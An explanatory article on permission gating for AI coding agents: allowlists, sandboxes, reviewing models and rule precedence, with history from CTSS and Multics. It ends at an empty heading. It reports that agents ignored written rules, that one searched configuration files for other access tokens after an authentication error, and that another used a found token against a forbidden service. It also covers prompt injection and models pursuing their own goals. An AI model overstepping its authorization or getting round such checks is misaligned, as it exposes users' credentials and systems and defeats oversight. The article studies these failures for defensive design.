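# Permission gating for AI agents: allowlists, call logs and deferred interruption

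## What happens between an agent's request and an external system

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, requests an action, receives the result and requests another action until it has finished. The model only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness reads that text and carries out the requests, for instance by running a command on the user's computer or contacting a service on the internet. Permission gating is the set of checks that determine whether each request goes through, fails or waits for someone to approve it.

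Most of the practical examples come from coding agents, because they work with a programmer's own files, commands and credentials. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of how their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, work. Claude Code can run any command that a user can type into a terminal, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the test and the code it covers. It runs the tests, and the error message points to a missing library, so it downloads the package. It edits the code and runs the tests again. Then it opens a ticket in the team's issue tracker to record the fault, and pushes a branch (a separate line of changes) to the server where the team keeps its code. Each of these routine steps is a separate request to the harness, and some of them change things that other people depend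 on.

### One call from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and their parameters, a note on the current directory, and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a final message for the user, which ends the turn.

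Gating is practical because a tool call is a structured record. To read a file, the Codex model outputs an item of the type "function_call", with the name of the tool ("shell"), the arguments (the command and the directory to run it in) and an identifier for the call. Anthropic's models produce much the same record under other labels; Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists an id, a name and an input. The harness, an ordinary program, parses the record and can compare the request with a list of rules before running anything.

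The permission gate makes this comparison and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". On "allow", the harness runs the tool immediately; on "deny", it does not run it; on "ask", it pauses and shows the call to a person. Anthropic's documentation on permissions gives an example in which Claude Code, in Manual mode, requests permission to run the tests. The person sees a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command (npm test), and can approve it once, approve all later commands of the same form, switch to a mode in which a second model does the reviewing, or refuse. When several rules match one call, a fixed order of precedence determines which rule applies.

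If the answer is allow, the tool runs. The harness then labels the test results with the identifier of the original call, adds them to the end of the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls this way within a single turn.

A refusal can return to the agent the same way a result does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when Claude Code's reviewing model blocks a call, the agent receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Because the model receives the denial as text, like any other tool result, the agent can continue the job.

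The gate decides whether a call starts, but it has much less control over what a program does once it is running. For that, the harness relies on a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits the files and network connections a program can use. For example, a rule that permits `npm test` permits whatever code the tests contain, and whoever writes the rule cannot foresee all of it. If that code tries to contact a server, the sandbox stops it. Claude Code's sandboxed commands have no network access by default, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

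A sandbox may also cover less than a user expects. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, run outside the sandbox and have to supply their own guardrails. The sandbox therefore doesn't cover an agent's action on somebody else's system when the agent opens its ticket through an MCP tool.

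### Which steps reach an external system

| Step in the example | Where it takes effect | External system involved |
|---|---|---|
| Read the test and the code | Files on the programmer's machine | None |
| Run the tests | Programs on the programmer's machine | None, unless the test code opens a connection |
| Download a package | Programmer's machine, with code from outside | The package registry |
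| Open a ticket | The issue tracker | The issue tracker |
| Push a branch | The team's code server | The code server |

In the first row, the agent reads a local file, but the harness then sends the contents to wherever the model runs, which for most users is a company's data centre. The harness does this as part of the loop, without the agent requesting it, so a gate on tool calls does not treat it as a separate request.

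The table uses "external" to mean outside the machine, but Claude Code's reviewing model uses it to mean outside a boundary of trust. Anthropic writes that, by default, the model trusts the working directory and the remote repositories already configured for that directory when the session began, and treats everything else as external. Pushing the branch sends data off the machine but stays inside this boundary, so it normally goes through without a prompt, though a branch whose name marks it as a deployment target gets closer scrutiny. Downloading the package is allowed by default if the project's manifest lists it, but a package the agent has just decided it needs has no such exemption. The ticket can be blocked if it would reveal internal file paths or customer data on a public project, unless the programmer authorized sharing those details with those readers.

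External steps deserve more suspicion mostly because nobody can reliably undo them, so the gate is the last place where anyone can prevent their effects. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the programmer can restore the copy with a couple of keystrokes. Anthropic states that this does not cover actions on databases, online services or deployments. A programmer can close a mistaken ticket, but colleagues may already have read it.

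### Why the check sits outside the model

The harness enforces permission rules regardless of how the model interprets them. A simpler but weaker measure is to tell the agent what not to do. Many software projects contain a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads at the start of every session, and a team can write "never push without asking" in it. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt or in such a file influence what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code permits.

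Without enforcement, an agent may not follow an instruction, even one that is clear, harmless and doesn't conflict with its task. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* by adding one easily checked policy to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. The policy required a marker comment in every function that the agent added or changed. They worded it in four ways and ran each version three times. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, complied fully in 64 to 78% of sessions, depending on the wording. Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 72% for a plain instruction down to 17% for one that began with "Never", and two open-weight models stayed below 21% with every wording. Models may well follow a safety rule, such as a ban on deleting data, more reliably than a rule about comments.

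Rules that tell an agent to hold back may work less well. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on the rules that open-source projects set for contributions made with AI. Where a rule told the agent to refuse the work or hand it over to a human, compliance was zero for all four, though some of the samples were small (0 of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%). The agents opened the policy file in only 3.5% of the runs that counted, but a failure to read it does not explain the zeros. Tsuchida and colleagues, who cite the same experiment, note that putting the exact text of the rule in the prompt did not improve the results. Compliance was higher in ordinary use. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories against the instructions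 in force at the time. The agents followed instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they never followed.

Only one of these experiments tested a written rule alongside an enforced one. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, switched off the agents' own permission prompts and put a simple, model-free filter in front of a mock online service. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps behind the filter, three times without a rules file and twice with one, and the filter blocked every attempt. In a separate set of 45 runs with a neutral file and no filter, such requests reached the service in 7. This is a small preprint by one researcher, and a script error left the most interesting case, a rules file with no filter, unmeasured. It therefore cannot show how much the file changes an agent's behaviour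 at a boundary. One result hints that the file has some effect. In all five runs without the file, one agent used an access token it had found in the repository, and with the file the token never reached the service. Instructions may well reduce the number of bad attempts, but here the filter blocked those that remained.

The theoretical case is older and does not depend on any particular compliance rate. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that security engineers build guarantees on components that behave the same way every time, which language models do not. If a model correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can keep trying to find the 1% of cases where it fails. Nobody can prove in advance that a model will always apply a policy, and better training would lower the failure rate without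 providing that guarantee.

Moving the check into the harness does not solve every problem. Christodorescu and colleagues also warn that a policy enforced only at the level of tool calls can leave gaps, which violates complete mediation, the principle that every access must pass through a check. Shell commands are an obvious example, since one line of text can do almost anything. Anthropic acknowledges that its own rules for matching a command's text cover the form in which the model usually writes the command, and are not a security boundary around the program. It directs users to the sandbox when a restriction has to hold. A gate that uses a reviewing model also reintroduces a probabilistic part, but that model is separate from the agent, so the agent does not judge its own request.

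### Four ways a call can do harm

Anthropic sorts the reasons for a dangerous action into four kinds, and backs two of them with experience from an internal incident log.

In the first case, overeager action, the agent understands the task and tries to help but goes further than the user authorized. In one entry from the log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through its work. Instead of asking for permission, it began searching configuration files and environment variables for other access tokens, any of which might have belonged to a different job. An agent that cannot push its branch could easily do the same.

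In an honest mistake, the agent has the facts wrong, typically about who owns something or how much an action will affect. A user in the log wrote "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have been somebody else's. Honest mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. Anthropic counts the deletion of remote branches after a misread instruction as overeager, but it could equally be called a mistake.

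The third kind is prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in material the agent will read, such as a web page or the notes in a downloaded package, to redirect the agent. The last is a model that pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced its reviewing model, it wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, but that applied to the models of the time and is no reason for confidence about later ones.

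The gate should block the action in all four cases, so it does not have to distinguish between them. The distinction matters more to the people who design the gate. A check for signs of malice would pass the token search and the cancelled job, because neither involved malice. Both lacked authorization, which depends on what the user asked for as much as on the command.

### Counting the gate's errors

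A gate can go wrong in two directions. A false block is a legitimate call that it refuses, and a missed action is a harmful or unauthorized call that it lets through. Each has its own rate, with its own denominator:

- false-block rate = legitimate calls refused ÷ all legitimate calls
- missed-action rate = harmful calls let through ÷ all harmful calls

Suppose coding agents make 1,000 calls in a week, of which 980 are legitimate and 20 are harmful. The gate refuses 49 of the legitimate calls and 16 of the harmful ones, and allows the other 4 harmful calls. Its false-block rate is 49 ÷ 980, or 5%, and its missed-action rate is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. An "ask" is counted by its final outcome, so a legitimate call that the programmer approves is not a false block, even though the interruption took some of her time.

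The gate's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. The gate refused 65 calls that week, and 49 of those refusals were wrong. A programmer who notices only the refusals will correctly conclude that about three in four are mistaken, although the gate interferes with just one legitimate call in twenty. Dividing the 4 missed actions by all 1,000 calls gives a failure rate of only 0.4%, but almost any gate looks excellent by that measure because harmful calls are rare. Even a gate that permitted everything would have a failure rate of just 2%.

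The false-block rate and the missed-action rate mean little separately, because a gate can eliminate missed actions by refusing every call, or false blocks by permitting every call. For the complete version of its first reviewing model, Anthropic reported a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real calls by its own employees and a missed-action rate of 17% on real overeager actions. The missed-action rate is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, and its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

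## How time-sharing systems guarded shared resources

Engineers first put this kind of check between programs and shared equipment in the early 1960s, when universities began letting several people use one computer at the same time. Before then, a large computer ran one job at a time. Van Vleck (2025) recalls in *The IBM 7094 and CTSS* that each job at MIT had the whole machine to itself, including all of its memory and every channel to the tape drives. A faulty program could therefore do little damage beyond its own run.

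A time-sharing computer could switch from one user's program to another's several times a second, and it kept everyone's files on the same disk. A program could therefore overwrite another user's work, through malice or a bug. Users wrote new programs all day and nobody could inspect them all beforehand, so the designers needed a check that would work no matter what a program tried to do.

### Forbidden instructions in CTSS

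MIT first demonstrated its Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) in November 1961, and later ran it on an IBM 7090 with special hardware. *The Compatible Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and colleagues, 1963) describes the machine's two banks of memory, A and B, each with 32,768 words. A control program called the supervisor stayed in bank A, and users' programs ran in bank B.

Before starting a user's program, the supervisor set two registers that defined the range of memory the program could use, then switched the machine into a restricted mode. If the program referred to an address outside its range, the hardware stopped it and passed control to the supervisor, a forced transfer known as a trap. A trap also occurred if the program tried to operate a disk or a typewriter, switch memory banks, leave the restricted mode or change the registers. The ban on changing the registers kept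 a program from widening its own memory range, which would have defeated the other restrictions.

A user's program still had to read files and print results, and it did so by breaking the rules on purpose. To print a line of text, it went through these steps, which Van Vleck describes:

1. The program executes an instruction that tries to jump into bank A, and supplies the name of a supervisor service, in this case WRFLXA.
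2. The jump is illegal in restricted mode, so the hardware traps to the supervisor.
3. A supervisor module looks up the name and finds where that service begins.
4. The service handles the line of text, and the supervisor returns control to the program.

Saltzer, in *CTSS Technical Notes*, adds that users had to do all their input and output through such calls, but could ask for a file by name and let the supervisor find it on the disk. An agent's tool call has much the same form, with the harness in the supervisor's place. *A User Machine in a Time-Sharing System* describes a similar design on a different computer, which has a user mode that traps a whole class of instructions instead of running them.

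The designers of IBM's Stretch computer chose a weaker arrangement. Stretch also used registers to limit each program's memory, and a program could change those registers only while interrupts were off. But any program could execute the instruction that turned interrupts off. According to Smotherman's history of protected modes, the designers relied on the compiler never to generate that instruction for a user's program. This gave no protection against programs written without the compiler. A team that relies on a line in AGENTS.md similarly trusts the agent not to make dangerous requests.

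CTSS also had a gap in its protection. Its hardware blocked a list of forbidden instructions, but the list did not cover a way of using one permitted instruction that froze the processor until an operator reset it by hand. The only safeguard was a warning to users. Van Vleck describes the one time this flaw was useful. In 1966 an administrator's mistake swapped the password file with the message of the day, and CTSS began to show everybody's password to each person who logged in. A user who noticed deliberately froze the machine to stop the leak. The swap happened because the editor gave its temporary file a fixed name. Memory protection did not prevent it, and an error like this, by someone with legitimate access, is hard for any gate to catch.

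### Access lists in Multics

MIT began work on a successor, Multics, in 1965 with Bell Laboratories and a computer manufacturer. Its designers wanted people to build on one another's programs and data, so they could not separate users completely. They needed a way to state who could use what.

Saltzer's *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics* describes the system as it stood in the summer of 1973. Multics stored information in segments, roughly equivalent to modern files, and each segment had an access control list. Every running program carried an unforgeable identifier made up of a person, a project and a personal compartment, such as Jones.Inventory.a. When the program tried to use a segment, the system compared this identifier with the entries on the list. Each entry also stated the kind of access: read, write, execute or none.

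Saltzer gives a list with two entries, in which an asterisk matches anything:

| Entry | Access |
|---|---|
| Smith.Inventory.* | none |
| *.Inventory.* | read and write |

Multics applies the first entry that matches the user. Jones, working on the Inventory project, matches the second entry and can read and write. Smith, on the same project, matches the first entry and gets no access. If Smith logs in under another project, such as Payroll, he matches neither entry and still gets no access, because Multics denies any access the list does not grant.

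The order of the entries matters, and Multics sorted them automatically, putting specific names before general ones. An earlier version left the sorting to users. One change to a shared list could then have a different effect on every file in a directory, and users often made mistakes. The designers replaced that more flexible scheme with one whose effects users could predict.

Saltzer concedes that the entry for Smith breaks one of Multics's design principles, that protection should rest on permission rather than exclusion. If an administrator mistypes an entry that grants access, a legitimate user is locked out and complains, but if she mistypes the entry that excludes Smith, he keeps his access and probably nobody notices. Multics allowed exclusions anyway because the alternative was to list every other member of his project.

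### Rings, gates and one call between them

An access list specifies what a person may do, but the same person runs many programs and may not want to trust them equally. In 1972 Schroeder and Saltzer illustrated the problem in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* with two users, A and B. A is willing to let B use some sensitive data, but only through a program written by A that audits each reference to the data. B must therefore have access only while that program is running.

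Multics guarded shared resources with eight levels of privilege called rings, numbered 0 to 7. A program in one ring could do everything the same user's programs in higher-numbered rings could do, and usually more.

| Ring | Use in Multics |
|---|---|
| 0 | Core of the supervisor, including access control and input and output |
| 1 | Rest of the supervisor, such as accounting and file searches |
| 2 and 3 | Protected subsystems that users build for one another |
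| 4 | Ordinary user programs |
| 5 | Untested programs, or programs borrowed from someone the user does not trust |
| 6 and 7 | Programs barred from calling the supervisor, such as a student's exercise under a grading program |

Any program could move to a less privileged ring. To move to a more privileged one, it had to enter at a gate, which in Multics was a location in a program that its author had designated as an entrance. The code there controlled what happened next. Otherwise, a caller could have jumped into the middle of a privileged program and skipped the lines that checked the request.

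The hardware stored three ring numbers with each segment, R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3, and the number of gates, G. The gates occupied the locations from 0 to G − 1. A program in ring *r*, above R2, could call location *w* only if

R2 < *r* ≤ R3 and *w* < G.

For example, a supervisor procedure might run in ring 1, accept calls from rings 2 to 5, and have three gates, so that R1 = 1, R2 = 1, R3 = 5 and G = 3. An ordinary program in ring 4 tries to call it.

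1. The program calls location 2. Since 1 < 4 ≤ 5 and 2 < 3, the processor allows the call. The same call from ring 6 would fail, and so would a call from ring 4 to location 40. In both cases the processor would trap to the supervisor.
2. The processor switches to ring 1. It gives the procedure a working area that programs in ring 4 cannot touch, and records that the caller was in ring 4.
3. The procedure reads the arguments that the program has passed to it. The processor checks each of these references as though ring 4 were still in control.
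4. The procedure finishes and control returns to ring 4. The caller cannot trick it into returning to a more privileged ring, because the processor recorded the number.

The third step guards against a program misusing a more privileged procedure. The program in ring 4 might pass the procedure an address in the accounting file for its result, though only rings 0 and 1 may write to that file. The procedure may write there, so a check on the procedure alone would pass. Multics therefore checked the effective ring, which was the highest of three things: the ring now running, any ring number stored with the address, and the highest ring that could have altered the address on its way. This limited each request to the authority of the least privileged program that could have influenced it. Here the effective ring is 4, so the processor refuses the write.

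User A can let user B use sensitive data only through an auditing program. A makes the data readable only from rings 0 through 3 and installs the auditing program in ring 3, with a gate that ring 4 can call. B's programs run in ring 4, so they cannot read the data directly and must call the gate. The auditing program records each request and determines what to return, so B cannot get the data without leaving a record. An agent's harness can do the same with a narrow tool that queries a database and logs each query, as long as the agent has no other route to the database.

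Schroeder and Saltzer judged access controls by four criteria. Functional capability means that users can express the protection they need naturally. Economy means that a control uses so little computing time and causes users so little inconvenience that neither determines whether people use it. Simplicity matters because people will trust a mechanism only if they can understand it completely and see that it cannot be bypassed. Programming generality means that people can combine programs, or change the protection around them, without rewriting the programs' internals. Schroeder and Saltzer admit that increasing capability usually makes the other three harder to achieve.

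The first version of Multics enforced its protection rings in software, which made each crossing between rings slow. To limit crossings, its designers used only three rings and for a while merged the two that belonged to the supervisor. They also left code in ring 0, the most privileged ring, that didn't need to be there. In the package that ran the typewriters, only copying data through shared buffers and starting the input/output channel needed protection, but the whole package ran in ring 0. People who approve an agent's calls face a similar temptation to grant more authority than the work requires when each approval takes time.

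### The reference monitor and the principles of 1975

Also in 1972, James Anderson set out the general idea in a study for the US Air Force. He called it a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource against a record of what is permitted. It must be protected from tampering by programs, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

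Few permission gates for agents would meet all three conditions. A rule checker in the harness can meet the first if the agent cannot edit the harness's settings. The second is harder to meet. Codex's sandbox, for example, does not cover tools that a user adds through MCP. A reviewing model fails the third because nobody can analyse a large language model completely.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles drawn from the experience of this period. Four apply directly to agents, and a fifth, psychological acceptability, concerns whether people will put up with the controls.

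The entry for Smith violated the principle of fail-safe defaults, which is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. Under this principle, a tool nobody has considered is unavailable to an agent until somebody allows it.

Saltzer's account of Multics shows a difficulty with complete mediation, which is that a system that remembers earlier decisions must also be able to withdraw them. Multics could revoke access immediately. A programmer who tells Claude Code to allow all later commands of the same form also creates a remembered decision, which may remain in force after the reason for it has gone.

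Least privilege means that each program and user has only the access needed for the job. Saltzer's two reasons for it are that accidents do less damage and that there are fewer programs to examine if someone suspects misuse. The second reason applies strongly to agents, which can make hundreds of calls in a turn.

Separation of privilege requires two parties to agree before a dangerous action goes ahead. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides on the 1975 paper, gives a missile launch as an example. A harness that needs a person's approval before it carries out an agent's request follows the same principle, but how well this protects depends on how carefully the person reviews each request.

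In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The gaps in agents' sandboxes are therefore part of a much older problem.

### Capabilities and the confused deputy

The two classic ways to record permissions are access lists and capabilities. An access list is stored with an object and lists the people who may use it. A capability, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966, is held by the program that uses the object. Saltzer and Schroeder call it an "unforgeable ticket" that gives whoever presents it access to the object.

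Access lists make it easy to see who can reach a file and to remove someone. A program that uses capabilities starts with none and receives one for each thing it needs, which makes it easy to keep its access small. Online services' access tokens work similarly, except that anyone who finds a copy of one can use it, as an agent did in Dhuri's experiment.

The strongest argument for capabilities comes from an accident that Norman Hardy described in 1988. A company kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs, in a system directory that also held the company's billing records. The compiler had permission to write files in that directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

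Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to indicate which authority it was using when it opened a file. Capabilities would have prevented the accident in this form, because the user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file and did not have one. The effective ring in Multics prevented the same confusion by checking the user's arguments against the user's own rights.

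An agent is an unusually exposed deputy because it holds the programmer's credentials and reads text from many people who don't have them. If a web page contains an instruction and the agent acts on it, the issue tracker or code server receives a valid request from the programmer's account. An access list that checks only identity will let the request through.

### How far the analogy holds

Default refusal, a single checked entrance and complete mediation apply to agents almost unchanged, because none of them depends on what the program is or how it chooses its actions. The hardware in CTSS stopped a forbidden disk operation regardless of why the program had attempted it, and a harness can treat a tool call the same way.

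Least privilege is harder to transfer to agents. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks, chooses the permissions it requests and presents them to the user at installation. Other people can examine the app's code to see whether it needs those permissions. An agent has no such developer and no finished program to examine, because it works out its actions as it goes. The only statement of what it should do is the user's request.

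In one example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. Nobody could have written this policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change, but by now the agent's context holds text from the page, which an outsider may have written. The system can work out a new policy safely by clearing the context first, but the agent then loses what it has learned.

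Time-sharing systems, like AI agents but unlike phones, did not have fixed programs. CTSS ran whatever its users typed in, and Multics set aside ring 5 for borrowed code that its users had not checked. Neither system had to predict what a program needed. In Multics, the owner of each segment decided who could use it, and the system enforced that decision on every program. Saltzer thought it important that users could control access themselves, because a single administrator would become a bottleneck and people would find ways around him.

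Multics checked whether Jones was allowed to write to a segment. When an agent works for Jones, that check usually passes for everything Jones can reach, so it rules out very little. The gate now needs to establish whether Jones wants this particular change as part of this task. No access list contains that information, and Jones himself may have expressed it only vaguely.

The protection against confused deputies is also difficult to reproduce for agents. Multics could calculate which rings might have influenced an address, because an address passed through only a few known places in memory. Any text in an agent's context may influence its next action. If a harness applied the Multics rule strictly, an agent that had read a public web page would have only the authority of the page's author and could do almost nothing for the programmer. Ignoring the page's influence would leave the agent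 open to the same kind of misuse as Hardy's compiler. Christodorescu and colleagues note that current systems have trouble even establishing where an instruction came from.

Multics could check every reference to a segment by type, since the processor distinguished reads, writes and executions. An agent that operates a web browser may produce only clicks and keystrokes, and the same click can close a window or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that rules about clicks and keystrokes make little sense, and point to a system that instead checks the browser's messages to the web server, where the effect of a click becomes visible.

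## Allowlists of tools and commands

A programmer writes rules for the harness that set what an agent may do. Each rule names a tool, sometimes with a pattern for the command or file, and is marked allow, ask or deny. People usually call the list of allow rules an allowlist, but it restricts the agent only if the harness refuses, or at least asks about, calls that no rule covers.

### The order of evaluation

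A single call can match several conflicting rules. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match, regardless of how specific the rules are. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for every command that begins with `aws` blocks `aws s3 ls` even if another rule allows that exact command. In Multics, by contrast, a narrow entry could restore access that a broad one withheld.

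The rules can come from the user, the project or the organization, and a deny rule from any of them blocks the call. A project's allow rules take effect only after the user confirms that she trusts the folder, since a stranger may have written them. Its deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

Other products resolve conflicts between rules differently. Codex applies the most restrictive matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*, which usually gives the same result as Claude Code. Gemini CLI gives each rule a priority number and applies the matching rule with the highest number, according to Google's *Policy engine*. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes an agent for cloud operations that checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules, so that a user can skip approval for a tool she has already validated. A team that copied its rules from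 Claude Code to Microsoft's agent could therefore lose some of its approval prompts without noticing.

Rules are only part of the sequence. For developers who build their own agents on Claude Code, Anthropic lists six steps:

1. **Hooks.** A hook is a program that the developer supplies and the harness runs before a tool call. It can refuse the call. If it approves, the deny and ask rules still apply.
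2. **Deny rules.** A match refuses the call.
3. **Ask rules.** A match sends the call to the callback in step 6.
4. **Permission mode.** The mode approves some of the remaining calls and passes others on.
5. **Allow rules.** A match approves the call. Calls that never need approval, such as reading a file in the working directory, also go through here.
6. **Callback.** A function in the developer's application answers whatever is left, for instance by showing the user a prompt.

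The callback does not run for a call that an earlier step has approved, so a safety check written into the callback does not run for tools on the allowlist. Anthropic recommends a hook for checks that must run on every call.

The rule that deny always wins has one exception. A user can install a "mod", an extension that runs its own code and can answer permission checks. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no organization-managed settings and the session has no Team or Enterprise login. Anyone who installs a mod is therefore trusting its author to respect every rule in the file.

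### How the mode settles the rest

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness prompts the user about most calls that no rule covers. In auto mode, it sends most of them to the reviewing model. The dontAsk mode refuses any call that would otherwise cause a prompt, which suits unattended runs. The bypassPermissions mode approves nearly every call.

If a developer allows only the `Read` tool but turns on bypassPermissions, the agent can still edit files and run shell commands, because the mode comes before the allow rules. The developer might wrongly believe that the agent can only read. An allow rule removes a prompt but doesn't forbid anything else. Anthropic's recipe for a locked-down agent combines allow rules with dontAsk, and even then the agent can read files in its working directory and run a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`.

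Codex splits the same choices between a sandbox mode, which determines what a command can touch, and an approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, under the "untrusted" policy Codex automatically runs only known-safe read operations, while under "on-request" the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks before leaving it. The "never" policy turns off prompts, but the sandbox still applies unless the user turns it off too.

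### One rule file, seven calls

The programmer with the failing test could use this rule file for Claude Code. In it, `Bash` is the shell tool and an asterisk matches any text.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push --force *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test)", "Bash(git push origin fix-*)"]
  }
}
```

A forced push can overwrite colleagues' work on the server, so she denies it. She wants to approve other pushes herself, except those to her own branches, whose names begin with "fix-".

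| Call | Matching rules | Manual | Auto | dontAsk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test and the code | None | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `npm test` | Allow | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Download a package | None | Asks | Reviewing model decides | Refused |
| Edit the code | None | Asks | Runs | Refused |
| Open a ticket through an MCP tool | None | Asks | Reviewing model decides | Refused |
| `git push origin fix-login` | Ask, allow | Asks | Asks | Refused |
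| `git push --force origin fix-login` | Deny, ask | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Her exception for the "fix-" branches has no effect because the broader ask rule comes first. If she deletes the ask rule, pushes to those branches will run without a prompt, and the mode will determine what happens to all other pushes.

No rule covers three of the seven calls, and their outcome depends on the mode. In dontAsk mode, the agent can find the fault but can't repair it, because no rule in the file permits edits. Before leaving the agent to work overnight, she would have to add rules that allow it to edit the source files and open the ticket.

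The agent might also combine two commands in one line, such as `npm test && git push origin fix-login`. Claude Code splits the line and checks each part. An ask or deny rule applies if it matches any part, and the line runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed. Similarly, for a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), an allow rule applies only if it matches both the link and its target, while a deny rule applies if it matches either.

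### Prefix rules and their breadth

Most rules for shell commands are prefix rules, which fix the first words of a command and leave the rest open. OpenAI (2026) published two of its own in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. One allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which display proposed code changes on GitHub. The other allows `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect the programs running on a cluster of servers. Engineers need these commands constantly for debugging. In Codex, "allow" means a command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt, so OpenAI reserves it for common commands it considers benign.

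Codex compares the command with the pattern word by word. The `gh` rule has three positions: "gh", then "pr", then either "view" or "list". `gh pr view 7888` matches, but `gh pr merge 7888` doesn't because its third word is different, so the rule doesn't permit it to leave the sandbox. A harmless command also fails to match if an option comes before "view". A rule's author can list examples that should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests them when it loads the file.

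Compound commands are harder to match. Codex splits a simple chain into separate commands and applies the strictest result, so a rule that allows `git add` doesn't also allow a deletion chained to it. If the line uses variables, wildcards or redirection, Codex treats the whole line as one command, which a rule allowing `git add` won't match. The programmer may get an unnecessary prompt, but that rule won't let a misread line run outside the sandbox.

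These precautions depend on a command's opening words showing what it will do. `gh pr view` can do little except display a proposed change, but `python` starts an interpreter that runs whatever program it receives. That program can delete files, contact a server or start other programs, so a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` allows nearly anything the user's account can do. Rules for tools that launch other commands have the same defect. Anthropic warns that a rule for `devbox run`, which runs a command inside a project's development environment, covers any command that follows, including one that deletes the project, and tells users to include the inner command in the rule.

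People write broad allowlist rules despite the risks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", but doesn't give a percentage. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. These users work at the company that makes Codex, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their rules. Trębacz and colleagues blame friction, because Codex by default stops for mundane network calls and simple Python scripts, and a single broad rule ends the interruptions.

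OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to write precise prefixes such as `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, and warns that broad ones often remove the boundary they are meant to enforce. The advice is sound, but even a precise rule for a test command permits any code the tests contain, and Codex runs that code outside the sandbox.

In Claude Code's auto mode, an allow rule normally approves a call before the reviewing model sees it, so a rule for `python*` would exempt every Python program from review. Anthropic states that to prevent this, Claude Code drops some allow rules when the user enters auto mode, including those for the whole shell, for interpreters followed by a wildcard and for package managers' run commands. It keeps narrow rules such as `npm test`, and restores the dropped rules when the user leaves auto mode. A user with a broad Python rule who switches back to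 Manual mode to be more careful therefore gets less checking of Python commands, because they now run with neither a prompt nor a review.

### Hiding a tool, refusing it or forbidding it in words

A developer who doesn't want an agent to issue refunds can leave the refund tool off the list of tools that the harness sends to the model. She can also keep it on the list and have the harness refuse calls to it. Or she can write "do not issue refunds" in the prompt.

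Claude Code hides a tool from the model if a deny rule contains only the tool's name, and blocks only matching calls if the rule also contains a pattern. For example, denying `Bash` removes the shell, while denying `Bash(rm *)` blocks only the commands that match. Google makes the same distinction in Gemini CLI, and notes that hiding a tool also saves space in the model's context. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has separate options for limiting which tools are listed for the model and for allowing or denying their use.

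Hiding a tool from the model works best when the tool has one function that the agent never needs. The model doesn't waste a turn on a call that will fail, and text on a web page can't easily steer it towards a tool it has never seen. But the shell is a single tool that runs many commands, so if the agent needs `npm test` and must not use `rm`, the harness has to check each call. Refusing a call also leaves a record of the attempt, which may be the first sign that something has gone wrong.

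Neither method removes an ability the agent also has through another tool. Anthropic points out that limiting its web-fetching tool doesn't prevent network access if the agent can still run download programs in the shell.

### The MCP proxy study

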